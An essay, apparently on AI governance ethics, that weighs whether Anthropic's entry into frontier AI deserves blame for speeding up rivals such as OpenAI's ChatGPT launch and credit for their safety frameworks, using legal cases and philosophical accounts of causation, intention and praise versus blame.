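Amodei compares the actual outcome with what would have happened if Anthropic had released Claude early, and finds a gain of a few months. The critics compare it with what would have happened if Anthropic had no chatbot, and find a loss of three or four months. Both can be right, but the speed effect is the change caused by the entrant's presence, so the critics' comparison is the appropriate one. Withholding Claude reduced the loss, perhaps by nearly half, but did not turn it into a gain.

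These figures are based on the assumptions that an early Claude would have caught on as ChatGPT did, and that no other company would have released a popular chatbot before March 2023. If Google or a start-up would have released one in January, Anthropic's project made the first popular chatbot arrive only a month or two earlier.

Whether a few months matter depends partly on what a developer does with them. When Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by six weeks in November 2026, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The loss in 2022 was at least twice as long. But a month probably mattered less in 2022 than in 2026, when AI models were far more capable and were writing much of the code used to develop their successors.

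The rumours also sped up a product release more than the underlying research, since both companies had already trained capable models. The larger effect came afterwards, when ChatGPT's success drew money and competitors into the industry. Blaming Anthropic for that whole boom, as some critics do, goes too far, because if the boom was coming anyway, the rumours brought it forward by about four months. Reuters wrote only that without the rivalry the boom "might not have arrived so quickly".

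### What Anthropic could have foreseen

Amodei understood the danger of provoking competitors. He told the podcast that he withheld Claude because he expected a release to start an arms race, and that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models". He might not have expected a rumour to be enough to provoke them. But news of a working chatbot was likely to get out, because Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI less than two years earlier and the two companies hired from the same small field.

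A developer that builds nothing gives rivals no reason to hurry, and one that builds in complete secrecy gives them very little. A leak gives them more reason, and a public demonstration or release gives them still more. Anthropic did not publicly demonstrate or release its chatbot, but word of it leaked. It could reasonably have foreseen that this work might make OpenAI hurry.

It is much less likely that Anthropic could have foreseen the scale of what followed, because OpenAI didn't foresee it either. In the passage Willison quotes, an employee recalls a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days. This is a good excuse for 2022 but not for later releases, because by then every developer had seen what a successful chatbot could do to the industry.

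### The same restraint as a signal of safety

In October 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a paper that praised Anthropic for withholding Claude. Helen Toner, who worked at the centre and sat on OpenAI's board, co-wrote it. The paper is about *costly signals*, which are statements or actions for which the sender will be harmed if it fails to keep its word. Outsiders learn very little when a company says it cares about safety, because any company can say so, and they learn more when it gives up revenue.

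The paper distinguishes four kinds of cost and places Anthropic's delay among the *installment costs*, which the sender incurs over time. It argues that by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, Anthropic showed that it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to spur.

So Anthropic has earned praise for restraint in not releasing Claude and a charge of provocation for having built it, and these judgements are compatible. A costly signal is evidence of the sender's intentions, so the paper's argument about Claude doesn't depend on any rival having slowed down. Someone can accept that argument and still think that Anthropic's presence made OpenAI launch sooner.

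A signal also has to reach the people it is meant to reassure. Reuters says that Anthropic later explained its decision to withhold Claude. In November 2022, OpenAI seems to have heard that Claude existed without any assurance that Anthropic would hold it back. CSET's summary warns that competitors can misread one another and escalate by accident, which describes this episode well. If Anthropic had publicly promised not to launch first, Altman might have kept to the March date, or he might have taken the promise as confirmation that Anthropic had something worth beating.

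### Claude 3 and the promise about the frontier

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, whose largest version, Opus, competed directly with OpenAI's best model. Some people in the AI safety community felt that Anthropic had broken its word. A comment in the forum discussion *Anthropic AI made the right call* summarizes their complaint. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had reported that Amodei committed the company not to "meaningfully advance the frontier". Others said that senior staff had privately given them the impression that Anthropic would stay at the frontier or behind it, although nobody could quote the words. The commenter did not think that Anthropic had violated its deployment commitments.

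Moskovitz's report is decent evidence of a private assurance, because he is named and describes what he was told. The impressions are much weaker evidence, and some participants doubted that Anthropic had ever said anything like that in public. People also disagreed about whether Opus advanced the frontier meaningfully or only slightly, with marketing that exaggerated the advance.

The promise matters less to whether rivals sped up than the heated dispute over it suggests. Breaking it could have been wrong even if no rival reacted, and rivals could have reacted without any promise. The promise is relevant mainly to whether Amodei foresaw the effect. A developer has little reason to promise not to push the frontier unless it believes that pushing it would make others hurry, so if Amodei made the promise, that is further evidence that he understood the risk.

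The critics still need an example of a rival that hurried because of Claude 3. OpenAI released GPT-4o ten weeks later, and there is evidence that it rushed. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI had given its safety staff only nine days for a set of tests because executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference. GPT-4o did come after Claude 3, but the testimony links the rush to Google, so the case doesn't meet the standard that the ChatGPT case met.

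The GPT-4o launch still helps show which work a hurried developer is likely to shorten. If OpenAI wants to release a model three months early, it can't easily cut training, because the new model has to outperform its competitors. It is more likely to cut safety tests or trials with users.

### Reactions to the releases of 2025 and 2026

The clearest later case is coding tools. Reuters reports that after Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code in late 2025, OpenAI focused even more on business software and moved more resources into its own coding product, Codex. Anthropic's success also demoralised some OpenAI staff, according to two of Reuters' sources, and OpenAI's chief revenue officer tried to reassure them.

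This is good evidence that Anthropic changed what OpenAI worked on. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI as a whole moved faster, because the resources may have come from projects that then slowed down. But AI developers use coding tools to build their next models, and Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merges into its own systems. Competition over coding is therefore more likely to speed up AI development than competition over, say, shopping or travel bookings.

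Anthropic's products have also influenced OpenAI more directly. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs. Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, after discovering that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. Sources told WIRED that OpenAI had compared Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing and safety, and had adjusted its models based on the results. OpenAI replied that companies routinely evaluate one another's systems to measure progress and improve safety.

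If the sources are right, the same access could have made OpenAI's models both more capable and safer. Anthropic tried to separate the two by cutting off general access but saying OpenAI could still use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The decision also protected Anthropic's business, but it is the kind of step an entrant would take if it wanted rivals to copy its safety work and not its capabilities.

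Release dates are much less informative. Fortune (2026) described "dueling releases" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. Because a model takes months to develop, neither company could have built its model in response to the other's launch. At most, one of them timed its release around the other's. OpenAI also filed confidentially to go public a week after Anthropic did in June 2026. It must have prepared most of the filing beforehand, although Reuters reports that Altman clashed with his finance chief over how tight the timetable was.

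OpenAI has also influenced Anthropic. Three of Reuters' sources said that around late 2024 Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, a company that ranks AI models, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, people bet that OpenAI will soon follow, "and vice versa". As with the embedded evaluators, which company seems to be following the other depends on where the account starts.

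If competition from Anthropic makes rivals hurry, some might slow down when Anthropic does. The six-week training delay is a chance to look for this, but it is too recent to have shown much. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders published a statement within hours of Amodei's essay, but they proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass humans, not a delay. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, but these came before Amodei announced the delay, so they can't be a reaction to it. Even if Google keeps the same pace through the winter, that would only show that six weeks of restraint by one company was not enough to slow it.

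### OpenAI as an earlier entrant

OpenAI was once such an entrant itself, founded in December 2015 partly as a safety-minded counterweight to Google. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, later disclosed in litigation, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that somebody other than Google ought to get there first. Anthropic's founders later reasoned similarly about OpenAI. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI had made claims like Anthropic's when it started, and that he left because he felt its leaders weren't taking those claims seriously.

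The evidence that OpenAI made Google hurry is at least as good as the evidence that Anthropic made OpenAI hurry. Google had kept LaMDA from general release. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's success, the New York Times reported on an internal presentation in which Google proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. The proposal was reported after ChatGPT's release, ChatGPT's popularity was an obvious way for OpenAI to influence Google, and the evidence comes from Google's own document. Anyone who holds Anthropic responsible for ChatGPT's release in November 2022 should, by the same reasoning, hold OpenAI responsible for what Google did next.

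An entrant can also create new entrants. Anthropic's founders gained experience building large models at OpenAI, which then gave them a reason to leave. The two companies kept reacting to each other in the years that followed, so although Amodei called those years "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running an AI company, they are a poor experiment for measuring either company's influence.

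### Would rivals have raced anyway?

Defenders of the entrant usually argue that its rivals would have raced without it. Dubach thinks that this half of Anthropic's founding argument, that powerful AI is coming whether or not careful companies build it, "is doing fine". The ChatGPT case supports the defence, because OpenAI and Google each had a chatbot in development and investors would have noticed the commercial possibilities sooner or later.

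But the defence often doesn't address the objection about timing. Critics can agree that OpenAI would have launched a chatbot eventually and still object that it launched one months early. A developer that considers six weeks very substantial in 2026 can't dismiss three or four months as unimportant just because the product was coming anyway.

The defence could also weaken Anthropic's claim to credit. The table compares the evidence for ChatGPT's early launch with the evidence that Anthropic influenced OpenAI's first safety framework, which is Anthropic's strongest claim to credit among the frameworks.

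| | OpenAI's safety framework, December 2023 | ChatGPT's launch, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Order in time | Three months after Anthropic's RSP | About two weeks after rumours of Claude |
| Known route | A public document, with METR and the British government also pressing the idea | Rumours that reached Altman |
| Testimony from inside OpenAI | None that gives the RSP as the reason | Four anonymous people who name Anthropic's project |
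| What would probably have happened otherwise | Some kind of framework within a year or so | A chatbot in about March 2023 |

The testimony that Anthropic sped up OpenAI's launch is stronger than the testimony that it prompted OpenAI's safety framework, and the other evidence is at least as strong. Anyone who rejects the first claim because commercial pressure would have made OpenAI hurry anyway must also reject the second, because METR and the British government were already pressing for a framework. When Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies "all followed suit" after the RSP, he relied only on the order of events. By that standard, Anthropic is also responsible for OpenAI's early launch.

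A better defence is that rivals already have reasons to hurry but need a push to be careful, because speed usually makes a company money and safety usually costs it some. If so, an entrant probably makes less difference to their speed than to their safety. This argument is compatible with symmetry of proof, but it is awkward for the entrant, because if rivals resist whatever costs them money, they will tend to copy the cheap safety practices.

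The incentive argument is strongest when rivals are already moving as fast as they can, because a new entrant can't speed them up further. OpenAI still had room to speed up in the autumn of 2022. It had two chatbot projects, no fixed launch date and some willingness to wait until March. By 2026 it faced strong competition from Google and others as well as Anthropic, so removing any one competitor would probably have changed its pace less than in 2022.

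That doesn't make the race inevitable. Each company can truthfully say that the others would continue without it, but together they make up the race. In The Week's *Anthropic*, a digest of press commentary from late 2026, Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic complains that the industry's most influential figures all describe AI progress as unstoppable, when people remain free to reject it. He is right that the claim partly describes the companies' own choices. But a single developer asked what its withdrawal would achieve can still fairly answer that progress would continue without it, provided that it has evidence about its rivals' plans and applies the same reasoning when someone credits it with their safety frameworks.

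## Does a rival's free choice break the link in both directions?

Even if rumours about Claude led OpenAI to launch ChatGPT early, Sam Altman gave the order. OpenAI's managers also chose to write a safety framework, and later to give evaluators access. Whether Anthropic can deserve credit or blame for these decisions depends on how a free choice affects the responsibility of whoever prompted it.

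Lawyers and philosophers have defended two opposed principles. One is the *blocking principle*, that a free and informed act by a second person normally ends the first person's responsibility for what follows. The other is the *pass-through principle*, that the first person can remain responsible despite that act. Either principle leads to the same conclusion about credit and blame if people apply it evenly, so an entrant that wants the credit without the blame needs a further reason to treat the two effects differently. It could argue that it intended only the safety effect, that it could foresee only the safety effect, that its rivals were less free in one case than in the other, or that hurrying was a wrong and only the rivals should answer for it.

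### The blocking principle

The best-known version comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the Oxford legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They held that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the first of responsibility, unless the two are acting together. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (Du Bois-Pedain, 2021) describes how the House of Lords relied on their book in *Kennedy (No 2)*. A man had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The judges held that the supplier was not guilty of manslaughter, because the other man was an informed adult who chose to inject himself.

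Hart and Honoré thought that people judge responsibility by comparison with the simplest cases, in which someone pushes or breaks a thing and everybody says "He did it" (quoted in Steward 2014, *Causing Things and Doing Things*). A man who drops a cigarette in dry grass and burns down a barn has done much the same thing at longer range, since the fire needed only normal conditions such as grass and wind. If a second man has to decide to carry the flame to the barn, the first man's act no longer resembles those cases. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds that psychology experiments support this account of how people connect choices with causes. The principle is more than a lawyers' convention, though people could still be wrong to think this way.

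In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation in the law*, Honoré defends a limit on the outcomes that people attribute to an agent, "whether achievements or failures". Without such a limit, he argues, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parents, teachers, doctors and grant-givers who made it possible. By the same reasoning, OpenAI gets the credit for its safety framework and the blame for rushing its early launch, and Anthropic gets neither.

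Most people would still give a good teacher some credit for a student's success, and Honoré denies only that the success belongs equally to the teacher. A softer blocking principle could therefore leave the entrant a small share of the credit for a rival's framework. But bad teachers contribute to their students' failures, so the entrant would also keep a small share of the blame for a rival's haste.

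### The pass-through principle

Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, defends the opposite view with a case that borrows characters from the television series *The Wire*. Stringer wants Mouzone dead and knows that Mouzone murdered Omar's lover. Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells him the truth, knowing there is a 0.8 probability that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar could resist his desire for revenge, but he freely decides to act on it and shoots Mouzone dead.

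Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with a 0.8 probability of success. His argument has four steps.

1. Stringer speaks freely, knows what he is doing, and means his words to bring about a death, so he is to blame for speaking.
2. If an agent is to blame for an act because he intended and foresaw a bad outcome, and the act causes that outcome in roughly the way he expected, he is also to blame for the outcome.
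3. Stringer's words caused Omar to kill Mouzone in roughly the way he expected.
4. So Stringer is to blame for the killing, just as he would be if he had pulled the trigger.

In one case a gun comes between Stringer's act and the death, and in the other a person, Omar, does. Blomberg doesn't think this difference makes either Stringer or Omar less to blame. He rejects the "pie model", in which the blame for a wrong is a fixed amount, so more for one person means less for the others. He thinks Omar and Stringer can each be fully to blame for the same killing. If he is right, Altman's responsibility for the launch date doesn't reduce Anthropic's, and OpenAI's credit for its framework doesn't reduce Anthropic's credit for it.

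Some philosophers object that nobody can cause another person's free act. Blomberg replies that this would make ordinary conversation mysterious, because someone who asks a stranger for directions causes the stranger to answer, though the stranger could have walked on. A better objection is that Stringer has less control over Omar than a shooter has over a bullet, since Omar might notice a police car outside Mouzone's house and go home. Blomberg grants that a human intermediary often makes the chain of causes more fragile, but he thinks this matters mainly because a fragile chain is usually harder to predict. If Stringer knows Omar well enough to predict what he will do, the fragility doesn't excuse Stringer.

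Blomberg knows of no legal system that would convict Stringer. He suggests that courts may have a good practical reason for this, since they can seldom find out what someone like Stringer foresaw. That reason is weaker in a moral argument about Anthropic, because Amodei has said publicly what he expected rivals to do.

Talbert (2024), in *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes*, quotes a more general principle of derivative responsibility from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio's 2016 book. If an agent is responsible for one thing, and that thing causes another, the agent is also responsible for the second, provided the agent meets the knowledge conditions for responsibility. Sartorio makes no exception for effects that pass through other people's choices, and the principle applies to both good and bad effects.

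Blomberg explicitly sets praise aside, so he does not prove that credit passes through free choices. But he defines a responsible agent as a suitable target for blame if the outcome is bad and for praise if it is good. His rule for passing responsibility from an act to its outcome also does not require the outcome to be bad.

Suppose Omar wrongly believes Mouzone murdered someone and sets out to kill him. Stringer, hoping to save Mouzone, shows Omar proof that the death was an accident, and Omar freely puts his gun away. If Stringer could be responsible for a killing that his words led Omar to commit, he can also be responsible for this rescue. Whether he deserves praise may depend on why he spoke, but Omar's free choice doesn't rule it out. An entrant would likewise be responsible for both a rival's framework and the rival's early launch, to the extent that the entrant caused and foresaw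 them.

Talbert rejects an assumption behind this approach, that outcomes can make people more blameworthy. He argues that people deserve blame for motives and intentions that disregard others, whatever the outcome. He thinks outcomes don't in themselves reflect well on anyone either, so his view also treats credit and blame alike. An entrant would get neither credit nor blame for its rivals' conduct, and people would judge it on its own choices and its reasons for them. The lost credit would matter considerably to a company that justifies itself by its influence. The company would still have to answer for any risk it knowingly imposed on others.

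### Intending only the safety effect

Hart and Honoré made an exception to the rule that a free choice blocks responsibility. Responsibility can pass to someone who induces an act, for example by persuasion or bribery, if he intends the other person to do it. This exception gives the entrant its most principled argument for keeping the credit and avoiding the blame. When Amodei asks recruits to tell other companies which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, he is trying to induce those companies to adopt it. He didn't spread rumours about Claude to make OpenAI hurry. Anthropic could therefore get credit for its rivals' safety, while their free choices still kept it from being blamed for their speed.

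The factual claim about intention is probably correct. The race to the top would have failed if no rival had copied Anthropic's safety practices, but Anthropic's plan would have gone better if no rival had hurried. Even when Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, he describes a drawback of the plan rather than a part of it.

Intention also matters in court. In *Field*, a man who stood to inherit under an older man's will secretly drugged him for months, then encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky, intending him to die. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, although the victim knew he was drinking whisky and chose to do so. Du Bois-Pedain finds it hard to explain the ruling by saying that the victim's choice was uninformed. She puts more weight on the defendant's long manipulation of the victim and his intention to kill.

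These are reasons to extend responsibility for intended outcomes, but people are also responsible for many outcomes they did not intend. Someone acts *recklessly* by consciously taking an unjustified risk, and *negligently* by failing to notice or guard against a risk as a reasonable person would. Blomberg thinks it plausible that a person who recklessly or negligently brings about someone else's wrongdoing is to blame for it, though less than someone who intended it. On that view, an entrant that carelessly provoked its rivals still deserves blame, but less than one that set out to provoke them.

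In tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, a third person's act does not excuse someone's careless conduct if the danger of that act is what made the conduct careless. In the English case of *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out and left the front door unlocked, and a thief came in and stole jewellery. Although the thief acted freely and the decorator did not want a theft, the decorator had to pay, because the possibility of thieves is the main reason for locking a door.

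This rule belongs to a wider theory that limits responsibility to harms "within the risk", meaning harms of the type that the conduct made more likely. Whether a harm qualifies can depend on how the risk is described, as an example in Honoré's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows. Someone wrongfully blocks a path and forces a walker to take a dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker slips into the water, that is plainly within the risk. If a passer-by throws him in, it is unclear whether the harm is within the risk, because the risk of falling into a canal may not be the same as the risk of being pushed.

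The speed effect is an easier case. Critics' main worry about a new frontier developer is that its rivals will hurry, and Amodei gave the same reason for withholding Claude. So hurrying falls within the risk under almost any description of that risk. If a rival committed fraud to win back customers, the fraud would probably fall outside it.

The rule also requires a careless act. Du Bois-Pedain discusses the case of *Hughes*, in which an unlicensed and uninsured motorist was driving carefully when another driver, exhausted and high on heroin, swerved into his path and died. The accident would not have happened if the motorist had stayed at home, but the Supreme Court held that he had not caused the death in the sense the offence required, because there was nothing to criticise in the way he drove.

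In the same way, critics of Anthropic must point to something careless it did, beyond merely existing as a competitor. They could say it built a chatbot without doing enough to prevent leaks, or failed to reassure OpenAI that it would not launch first. An entrant that had good reasons for taking the risk, and took sensible precautions, could answer this charge. But that defence concerns the entrant's own conduct, so it would work just as well if its rivals had no free choice in how they responded.

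Relying on intention would take some credit away from the entrant too. If responsibility passes through a free choice only when the first agent intended the result, the entrant can't claim credit for safety improvements it never tried to bring about, such as any that a rival made after studying Claude on its own initiative.

### Foreseeing only the safety effect

An entrant could also argue that it expected rivals to copy its safety practices but had no way of knowing that they would hurry. Sartorio's conditions about knowledge allow this argument, as does the common view that people should not be liable for harm they could not have foreseen.

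If a lack of foreseeability ruled out either credit or blame in 2023, it would more naturally have ruled out credit. Amodei kept Claude from the public because he feared an arms race, so he thought rivals might hurry. It was harder to predict that they would copy the RSP. Companies had often rushed products to market to beat a competitor, but no AI developer had yet published a framework like the RSP, so there was no record of how others would react to one.

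The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in "Causing Voluntary Actions" (1966), proposed a test that makes the entrant's position worse. As du Bois-Pedain quotes him, he held that the more "expectable" a person's behaviour is, voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the connection with what prompted it. He rejected Hart and Honoré's view that voluntary acts have a special power to break that connection. A commercial company's haste under competition is highly expectable, so by Feinberg's test it is unlikely to break the link to the entrant.

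But Feinberg also compared prompting someone to pulling a trigger, and this comparison could help the entrant. If the slightest touch sets someone off, that person's own character mostly explains the act, but if it took a hard pull, the act belongs partly to whoever pulled. OpenAI already had two chatbot projects, and a rumour was enough to make it hurry, which suggests a light trigger. Safety practices usually cost money, so a company may need a harder pull to adopt them. An entrant could then deserve a larger share of the credit for its rivals' safety than of the blame for their speed.

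This is a legitimate reason to give the two effects different weights, because it applies the same test to both, but it doesn't always favour the entrant. Altman promised to embed evaluators on the same day that Amodei proposed it, so he seems to have needed very little prompting. METR and the British government were also influencing OpenAI when it wrote its first framework.

The fact that a rival was easy to provoke isn't always an excuse, either. Du Bois-Pedain points out that it does not relieve someone of responsibility for consciously exploiting another person's weakness. Anthropic did not exploit OpenAI's eagerness in this way, but anyone who knows that a rival is easy to provoke has more reason to be careful around it.

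The argument from foreseeability still applies to the scale of the speed effect. Even OpenAI did not expect so many people to use ChatGPT, so it would be unfair to blame Anthropic for the full consequences of bringing the launch forward. According to Honoré's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, however, some legal theorists think a careless person should bear the risk of unforeseeably extensive harm, provided that it is the type of harm the law was trying to prevent. That may be a sensible rule for deciding who pays, but moral blame should depend more on what an agent could have expected. The same limit should apply to credit for a safety practice that turns out to be far more useful than anyone had imagined.

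### Rivals under pressure

The blocking principle applies only if the second person acts freely. Glanville Williams, a leading scholar of English criminal law who defended the principle, made an exception for people who act under "pressure or stress resulting from the defendant's conduct", as Blomberg quotes him. An entrant could try to apply this exception only to its effect on rivals' safety practices. Amodei says market-like forces induce rivals to match Anthropic's safety practices. If those forces left a rival with little choice, its decision to match those practices would not block Anthropic's credit.

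Market forces also push rivals to move faster. A company that loses a researcher because Anthropic seems more responsible has a reason to improve its safety practices, but if it loses a customer because Claude writes better code, it has a reason to release its next model sooner. To take the credit without the blame, Anthropic would have to show that it put much more pressure on its rivals' safety teams than on their product teams, which nobody has shown.

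A more plausible argument is that most of the pressure for speed comes from elsewhere. By 2026 OpenAI would have felt it from Google and investors even without Anthropic. That makes Anthropic's share of the pressure smaller, but it has no bearing on how freely OpenAI responded.

Commercial pressure rarely makes a choice unfree. The exception is meant for much more extreme situations, such as the one in *Wallace*, where a woman threw acid over a former lover while he slept. After more than a year of pain and worsening disability, he asked doctors in Belgium to end his life, and they did. The Court of Appeal ruled that a jury could consider whether she had caused his death, though the jury convicted her of a lesser offence. Du Bois-Pedain argues that his careful and competent decision did not break the link, because the attack had destroyed every prospect that made him want to live. A company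 that expects to lose customers is in a very different position, and OpenAI could have held its chatbot back until March.

Honoré (1998), in *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, gives a further reason not to give competitive pressure too much weight. He uses the word "responsible" broadly, so that even someone who hands money to a mugger is responsible for handing it over, though nobody would blame him. People can be responsible for what they do and also act because of their circumstances. He also says that people gain credit for getting things right and incur blame for getting them wrong. Competition may make a rival's haste easier to forgive and its better safety practices less admirable, but the rival is still responsible for both. The same is true of the entrant, which is also under competitive pressure.

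### When the response is a wrong in itself

The remaining argument is the only one that by nature can block blame but not credit. If a rival responds to the entrant by doing something wrong, the entrant can say that it acted properly and that the wrong belongs to the rival.

In the English case *Beatty v Gillbanks* (1882), members of the Salvation Army had marched through Weston-super-Mare knowing that a group called the Skeleton Army would probably attack them, as it had before. Magistrates treated the march as an unlawful assembly and ordered its leaders to keep the peace. The High Court reversed the decision. It accepted that people are liable for the natural consequences of their acts, but held that the natural consequences of a lawful march did not include other people's unlawful violence, even if the marchers expected it.

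This rule exists for a good reason. If the threat of an attack made a peaceful march unlawful, any mob could ban any march by threatening to attack it. The entrant can similarly argue that if rivals' recklessness made it wrong to compete with them, the most reckless companies could keep careful ones out of the industry by promising to cut corners whenever one appeared. Critics should take this argument seriously because it holds even when the entrant knows how its rivals will react.

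Negligence law limits responsibility in a similar way. According to *Legal causation*, a guide from the Hong Kong legal information service CLIC, a third party's act may break the link if it is deliberate, or so unreasonable that it eclipses the original carelessness. Unlike the marchers, a person who relies on this rule may have done something wrong first.

The marchers' defence works for the entrant only if what it was doing was permissible apart from its effect on rivals. Walking through a town and singing hymns clearly qualifies. Building frontier AI is legal, but it is not as obviously harmless. Anthropic itself thinks its models need strict safeguards against helping people make biological weapons. Someone who believes no company can yet build such systems safely will not accept that the entrant's conduct was permissible.

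Anthropic's founding argument for building a dangerous technology was partly that the company's presence would improve how others built it. A company that counts its rivals' good responses in favor of its own conduct can't leave out the bad ones when critics ask whether that conduct is permissible.

The Salvation Army hoped to change people too. The Spectator's *The Law and the Salvation Army* attributed the Army's unpopularity to its virtues, since it preached religion to the irreligious and sobriety to drunkards. But its right to march did not depend on whether it converted anyone. An entrant could similarly argue that any company may build frontier AI if its safeguards are good enough. It would then have to show that its own safeguards met that standard, without counting its influence on others.

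How someone provokes others also matters. In *Wise v Dunning* (1902), the High Court upheld an order against a Protestant preacher in Liverpool who had repeatedly insulted Catholics and caused disturbances. He was free to preach, but violence was a natural consequence of the way he did it. The marchers are a closer match for an entrant that releases a carefully tested model than for one that exaggerates its lead to embarrass competitors.

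The defence also requires the rivals' response to be wrong, which a developer can't comfortably say while matching their speed. Anthropic reacts to competitors too, and reportedly followed OpenAI into reasoning models. If speeding up because a competitor is doing well is wrong, Anthropic seems to have done wrong too. Similarly, if the marchers in *Beatty v Gillbanks* had thrown stones at the Skeleton Army, they could still have complained truthfully about its violence, but they could not have claimed to be peaceful. If speeding up isn't wrong, the case doesn't help Anthropic, because the judgment concerned unlawful responses.

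The entrant can partly escape this problem by distinguishing haste from carelessness, since a company can work quickly without skipping safety tests. An entrant that completes its own tests can consistently call it wrong to skip them. So if a rival reacted to a carefully tested version of Claude by cutting its own tests short, the entrant would have a reasonable case for leaving the blame with the rival. Its case would be much weaker if the rival ran every test and launched three months earlier. The public would lose time to prepare, but the rival would have done nothing that the entrant doesn't do itself.

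Even for skipped tests, the comparison with 1882 is imperfect. The authorities in Weston-super-Mare could have arrested the attackers, protecting both the march and the town. No authority has similar power over an AI developer that moves too fast, and many of the people at risk have no part in the competition. Someone who knows that a march will get bystanders hurt and that no police will come has a reason to choose another route or warn people first. The attackers still commit the violence, but a marcher who ignores the danger to bystanders may be reckless. An entrant that expects its rivals to cut corners has a similar duty to reduce the provocation where it can.

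The table sets out how much of each argument for one-sided treatment remains.

| Ground | What it would block | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant intended only the safety effect | Blame for rivals' speed, and credit for any safety improvements that it did not intend | In part. It reduces the blame, but an entrant that carelessly provoked its rivals still deserves some |
| The entrant could foresee only the safety effect | Blame for haste that it could not have expected | Only for the scale of what followed ChatGPT. Amodei expected that rivals might hurry |
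| Rivals were less free when they improved their safety than when they hurried | Blame for speed, while credit for safety passes through | No. Market forces press for both, and rivals remain free enough to answer for both |
| Hurrying was the rivals' own wrong | Blame for wrongful responses, and never credit | In part. It can cover a rival's skipped tests if the entrant's own conduct is permissible and careful, but not an earlier launch alone |

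## Does credit demand more than blame?

Even if the entrant is responsible for both effects, despite its rivals' free choices, it might deserve credit without blame, or blame without credit, if the two have different conditions. *Moral Bookkeeping* (Douven, Hindriks and Wenmackers, 2023) reports that most philosophers think credit is harder to earn. It calls this view the *mens rea asymmetry*, after the legal term for a guilty mind. On this view, someone must intend a good outcome to be praised for it, but can be blamed for a bad outcome without intending it.

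### Why praise needs an intention

The usual defence of the asymmetry starts from people's reasons for acting. As Douven and colleagues describe it, someone earns praise by doing the right thing for the right reasons. If a man shoves a stranger out of his way and happens to save her from a falling roof tile, he hasn't earned her gratitude, because her safety was not among his reasons. The philosopher Michael Stocker argued in 1973 that no act is praiseworthy without a good intention, though an act can be blameworthy without a bad one.

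Blame is different because people can fail to respond to reasons without aiming at anything bad. On T.M. Scanlon's account, a blameworthy person flouts the reasons they have, which can include ignoring them. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message didn't want to hit anyone, but he deserves blame because he ignored a reason to watch the road, the danger to cyclists.

Nomy Arpaly explains the asymmetry in terms of good will, meaning responsiveness to moral reasons. Praise requires good will, but a person can deserve blame merely for having too little of it, so indifference, like malice, is a basis for blame. Everyday vocabulary fits her account. The psychologists Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle, whom Douven and colleagues cite, point out that words such as "reckless" and "negligent" have no positive counterparts.

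Zardai (2022), in *Making Sense of the Knobe-effect*, reaches a similar view by separating intentional acts from voluntary ones. People do something intentionally when they are trying to do it, and voluntarily when they act without ignorance or compulsion. He thinks an act deserves praise only if it is both, while either is enough for blame.

### What the entrant intended

Anthropic can meet the intention condition for at least part of the safety effect, because it hoped that Amodei's messages through recruits and the first RSP would influence rivals.

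The speed effect was probably unintended, but it was voluntary in Zardai's sense, because Amodei knew that Anthropic's models could make rivals hurry and nobody forced the company to build them. Even if Anthropic did not mean to speed rivals up, that would answer only an accusation of malice, and the charge of acceleration does not depend on malice.

Douven and colleagues can think of only one philosopher who might reject the asymmetry, John Mackie. He held that people are responsible for all and only their intentional actions, but he counted side effects that they foresaw or accepted as intentional. So even on his view, an entrant that knowingly accepted the speed effect is responsible for it.

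The asymmetry therefore helps the critics more than the entrant. An entrant that cared only about profit could deserve blame for its rivals' haste but no credit for their safety frameworks, even if it caused both.

Blame still requires a fault. On Scanlon's and Arpaly's accounts, someone deserves blame for an unintended harm when they gave too little weight to the reasons against causing it. An entrant with a good justification, like the surgeon who removes a leg to save a life, therefore does not share the fault of the driver with the phone.

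The evidence is mixed on how seriously Anthropic took the speed effect. The company lost the lead in consumer AI by withholding Claude in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with indifference. But Amodei's public account of acceleration is much shorter than his account of how good practices spread. Douven and colleagues treat inattention as enough for blame, because it reveals a lack of moral concern. Anthropic may have studied the question privately, and if so, publishing the results would be a good answer to this criticism.

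### Commercial motives

Immanuel Kant gave the example of a shopkeeper who charges every customer a fair price because honesty is good for business. Kant thought the shopkeeper did the right thing but that the act had no moral worth. People may similarly suspect that a developer adopts safety practices because they attract recruits and customers.

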